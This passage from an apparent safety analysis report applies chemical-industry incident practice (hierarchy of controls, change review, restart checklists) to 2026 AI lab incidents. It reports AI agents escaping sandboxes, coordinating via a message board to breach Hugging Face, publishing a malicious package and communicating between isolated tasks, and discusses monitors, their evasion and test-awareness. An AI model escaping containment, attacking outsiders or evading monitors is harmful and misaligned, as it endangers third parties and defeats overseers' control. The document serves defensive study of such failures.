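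One open question is when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or several. In their 2026 reports, Anthropic counted four runs against the same company as one incident, and AISI described 19 actions in 10 runs as one incident. OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face and the takeover of its own research cluster as separate chains of events, although they came from the same series of tests. Because the organizations counted differently, the sum of their totals in a database would be meaningless.

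Dates cause similar trouble. The European Commission's draft form asks when an incident started, when it ended and when it was detected, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the form doesn't define these terms. The end could be the day the harm stopped or the day someone repaired the system. For Anthropic's January incident, those days were months apart.

Forms also differ in how much detail they require about causes. The Commission asks only for a likely cause at first, and for root causes in a final report. The OECD's framework has detailed categories from the start, such as human error and intentional misuse. The Commission's approach suits agent testing better, since Anthropic changed its mind about the causes within two months. A lab that had to choose a category in the first week might feel committed to it.

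Sidhu and colleagues are less worried about competing classification systems, because a database can use both one that sorts incidents by cause and one that sorts them by harm. But they warn that categories based on technology go out of date. A scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

They also recommend preserving the organisational background to an incident, including design decisions, assumptions about risk, and staff approval and escalation routes. OpenAI's report lacks nearly all of this. Automatic monitoring can't supply all of it. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

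The researchers propose their own monitoring guidelines and reporting template, which would make reports easier to compare. Their discussion of monitoring deliberately covers only systems already in use, but all the incidents of summer 2026 began in tests. A lab could therefore follow the monitoring advice and still not monitor the test runs that went wrong.

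## How do findings become lasting changes, and when may testing resume?

An investigation's recommendations protect people only once someone has carried them out and checked that they work. Chemical companies have established methods for choosing remedies, reviewing changes, restarting a plant and tracking unfinished work. Most of the dozens of remedies that AI labs announced after the summer of 2026 can be judged by the same methods.

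### Removing the hazard before relying on procedure

The hierarchy of controls ranks remedies by how little they depend on people doing the right thing every time. A company should first try to remove the hazard, and rely on training and procedures only for whatever danger is left. The table applies its five levels to the accident at La Porte and to the labs' main remedies.

| Level | La Porte | OpenAI | Anthropic |
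|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination: remove the hazard | Empty the reactor before the job | Offline environments for training and testing advanced models | No internet access by default in partners' hacking tests; a check that each task is solvable |
| Substitution: use something less hazardous | Fit a valve that workers can lock by hand, so nobody has to take it apart | Training that rewards models for stopping when a task is broken | Stricter vetting of training tasks that reward cheating |
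| Engineering controls: put a device in the way | Tamper-resistant fasteners on the cover | Stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation | Stronger sandboxes; a classifier that blocks escape attempts |
| Administrative controls: tell people what to do | Training and a written procedure | A 30-minute rule for alerts; an escalation protocol | Written limits in every prompt; a human told of every blocked attempt |
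| Protective equipment: shield whoever is exposed | Acid-resistant suits | None | None |

The last row is empty for the labs because the people at risk are strangers who don't know that a test is taking place.

Training is hard to rank among safeguards. It could belong near the top, because a model that never attacked outsiders would make most other safeguards unnecessary. But nobody can yet measure a model's restraint as reliably as an engineer who switches to a weaker acid can measure the acid's strength. A lab that improves its training should therefore keep its sandboxes as strong as before.

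Monitoring can belong to either of two levels, depending on what happens after an alert. Anthropic's classifier blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human, so it works even if nobody responds. OpenAI's rule depends on staff, whom it aims to notify within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. It pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

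That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where agents took most of a day to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. It might have been too slow for the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, which 15 outside machines installed in less than an hour. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responded.

The rule's main benefit is that doubt now leads to a pause. A confirmed alert of the most severe kind should stop a run, whereas on 27 June on-call staff let a run continue. However, OpenAI says the rule applies to the monitors that read agents' reasoning, and the June alert came from a network security tool. In August, OpenAI was still developing the framework for deciding which security signals staff must escalate.

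None of the 34 actions in OpenAI's August plan would remove unsolvable tasks from its tests, although agents on the message board mostly discussed such tasks. OpenAI is instead training models to recognise a broken task and stop. Tests can exclude unsolvable tasks and still include very hard ones, which are useful because a test that every model can finish doesn't measure the limits of their ability. Anthropic asks its partners only that tasks have a known solution.

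### Reviewing changes before they take effect

The 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, is the standard example of a failure in management of change, the safety review before a company alters a plant. Workers had bypassed a damaged reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe failed two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people.

The OSHA rule requires a written procedure that settles several points before a change:

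- the technical reason for it
- its effect on safety and health
- any new operating instructions
- how long it will last
- who must authorise it

A lab should review any increase in how long agents may reason, as well as any new model. At OpenAI, a higher reasoning limit was associated with more use of the message board. Small changes also need attention, because OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, each of which might look harmless to its reviewer.

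In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had accumulated. During its April freeze on changes, it rebuilt its review process and required staff to recertify every repaired training task before using it.

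Remedies can create new hazards. For example, a monitor that ends a run during training could teach the model to evade the monitor. Anthropic therefore modified its classifier before using it in training, to avoid rewarding evasion. A reviewer would want evidence that the modification worked, which Anthropic has not described.

A pre-startup safety review is the last check before a new or significantly modified plant receives hazardous chemicals. Under the OSHA rule, the company must confirm that:

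- the equipment matches its design
- adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place
- everyone who will run the process has been trained
- a new plant has had a hazard analysis, with its recommendations resolved, and a modified one has been through management of change

Anthropic similarly requires evaluation partners to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation, then have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A human supervises closely, and the trial takes place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This trial is a better check than reading a settings page because the model uses the same skills that caused the incidents.

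The requirements cover every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. This breadth matters because an earlier security effort was too narrow. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic now says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. A chemical investigator would ask who decided which systems the effort should cover.

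### Tracking recommendations until they are closed

The CSB can't force anyone to accept a recommendation, so it publishes what each recipient has done. Its staff assess the response and the board votes on a status. The CSB uses nine:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, awaiting response or evaluation | No substantive reply yet, or the board has not yet judged it |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans a suitable action and has given a written timetable |
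| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or has not replied within 270 days, but might still be persuaded |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient did what the board recommended |
| Closed, acceptable alternative | The recipient met the same aim in another way |
| Closed, exceeds recommendation | The recipient did more than the board recommended |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refused or did not reply, and the board has given up on persuasion |
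| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation, for example because the plant has shut |
| Closed, reconsidered or superseded | The board accepts the recipient's objection or has replaced the recommendation |

In November 2026 the CSB counted 1,061 recommendations, of which 932 (88%) were closed and 129 open. A recommendation can be closed even if its recipient refused it, so the 88% doesn't measure how many were carried out. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned* reports that the board issued 25 recommendations in fiscal year 2025 and closed 51, which reduced its backlog.

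Publishing the status also gives the board some leverage. In August 2025, the board publicly criticised Didion Milling, which had not acted on nine recommendations made after a 2017 explosion at its corn mill in Wisconsin. Coyle (2025), in *CSB Updated the Status of 15 Incident Recommendations*, reports that all nine moved to "acceptable response" the next month and attributes the change to the criticism. That is plausible, but eight years after the explosion, the new status records only a plan with a timetable and no completed work.

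By this standard, many of OpenAI's August actions would not even have counted as "open, acceptable response", because they had no due dates. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board both review the remedies and could track them, but neither publishes a status for each action. A lab could publish these statuses, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from a row reading "tool to halt tests across the company: in use since October, tested twice".

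### What the labs have completed or revised

By 31 August, Anthropic's own hacking tests and its partners' tests were running again under the new measures. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had also resumed, after a pause of several weeks for the riskier training tasks. Some high-risk tasks were still waiting for human review, and others for a better version of the classifier. Restarting in stages is sensible because a lab can resume safe work before the most dangerous work is ready.

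OpenAI also restarted in stages. It paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and kept its largest planned runs on hold after that. Smaller runs continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards.

In August, OpenAI's containment plan still let high-risk work use a stored copy of parts of the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, instead describes building "an offline world" for its models, which is closer to elimination. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. They found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These are the same kinds of failure as in July, but this time OpenAI found them by deliberate testing. By then it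 was resuming its frontier training.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, from probes that read a model's internal activity to automated investigations, followed by a human response. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of the written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Outsiders have tested only an older version of the monitoring system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports a number of new weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July, but does not evaluate the changes then in progress.

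Progress on the organisational remedies is harder to follow. In August, OpenAI said it would specify which teams must respond to an incident and who may stop a run or approve its restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, has a section on incident response and disclosure. However, OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of its separate review of how staff handled the early warnings. Without those results, outsiders can't tell whether the new protocol corrects what went wrong.

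### Would the new safeguards have stopped the attack?

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, and that its production harness and instructions can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Even if the first claim is true, a page "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could have come too late for the Modal customer. Agents took over that customer's application on the morning of 9 July, about 44 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the time of the first alert that would have led to a page.

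OpenAI tuned the monitor with hindsight, so a fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's builders had not studied. Anthropic has released the transcript of Mythos 5's package upload. OpenAI could run its monitor on that transcript, and the labs could exchange other transcripts privately.

The test would also have to count false alarms. If a monitor wrongly raises a severe alert in one run out of 1,000, a series of 30,000 runs would produce about 30 false alerts, and each could pause the tests. Staff who receive that many may start dismissing them, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with flagged training tasks. Even a perfect alert would show only that staff would have known about the attack. Drills, including some at weekends, would have to test whether they would have stopped it.

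The evidence for the hundredfold claim is weaker. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the number of runs nor the original rate. It attributes the improvement to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, its coding tool, in another. Even a hundredfold drop could leave too many attackers. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a proportional reduction would leave seven, and a single agent found the 14 credentials that made the attack possible. But with fewer agents, there might have been no message board through which to recruit the rest, so the real effect could be larger or smaller than this estimate.

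The result also helps only if OpenAI includes part of its production setup in the tests. Instructions to stay within bounds are a good candidate, since they need not make an agent worse at the permitted task.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this among the limits of its evaluations. An exercise built to resemble a famous incident is probably easier to recognise than most.

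The number of clean reruns limits how low an escape rate a lab can rule out. If an agent escapes in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, the highest escape rate still reasonably consistent with *n* clean runs. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%, or 300 escapes among 30,000 agents. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a lab would need about 30,000 clean runs. It would need more if agents can share what they find, because hundreds of others can then repeat one agent's escape.

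After-the-fact tests are still worth running because they can rule out a bad remedy with little effort. A monitor that misses the incident it was built to catch is not ready, but catching that incident is only the easiest test it will have to pass.

### A restart checklist

The checklist below adapts the pre-startup review to one paused hacking test. The last column applies the checklist to OpenAI's restart on 7 July, two days after the company took the compromised package service offline.

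| Question before restarting | Evidence that would answer it | Position on 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Do we know every way the agents got out, gained access or communicated? | An examination of the saved storage and transcripts | No: the leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
| Has one person collected the related alerts from every team? | A single list, going back to the first sign of trouble | No: nobody had connected the warnings of May and 27 June |
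| Has a capable model tried to get out of the repaired sandbox and failed? | Many supervised attempts, with no live connection behind the sandbox | No such trial reported |
| Has someone reviewed what changed? | A record covering the model, reasoning limit, tasks and services | No published review of the rebuilt service or the new research model |
| Can agents solve every task, or stop without penalty? | A known solution for each task, and a working way to give up | No: OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks |
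| Does the prompt say what is off limits? | The prompt itself | Unknown: OpenAI has not published it |
| Is a monitor watching every agent, and can it stop a run? | A drill with a planted escape attempt | No: the reasoning monitors were not running on these tests |
| Do the staff on duty have a rule for stopping? | A written rule, and names for every shift | Unknown, though staff had let a run continue after a confirmed alert |
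| Has someone who isn't responsible for the schedule approved the restart? | A signed approval | Unknown: OpenAI has not said who approved it |

A single "no" should delay the restart, and so should an "unknown", because the people in charge ought to be able to find out.

Staff could have answered some of these questions on 7 July, without hindsight. They could have known that the monitors were off, and they could have discovered the message board, since OpenAI had saved the service's storage and responders had identified the board ten days earlier. The next flaw in the package service was unknown, so a review of documents would not have revealed it, but a supervised trial might have. Agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed, which suggests that a few days of trials with the same model and enough agents would probably have exposed the route.

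OpenAI had some reassuring evidence, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on 6 July. But three failures are too few to show almost anything about a service that thousands of agents are about to probe. A method that works 63% of the time will still fail three times in a row in about 5% of cases.

The checklist would have delayed OpenAI, perhaps by weeks if it had to build new monitors first. It could have shortened the wait by restarting with a few dozen agents, solvable tasks and a copy of the software packages on a machine with no route to the internet. If those runs had no problems, it could have added more agents in steps, after setting a limit at which the tests would stop again. Staff would have to repeat the relevant parts of the review for each new model, since the evidence from the old model would no longer apply.
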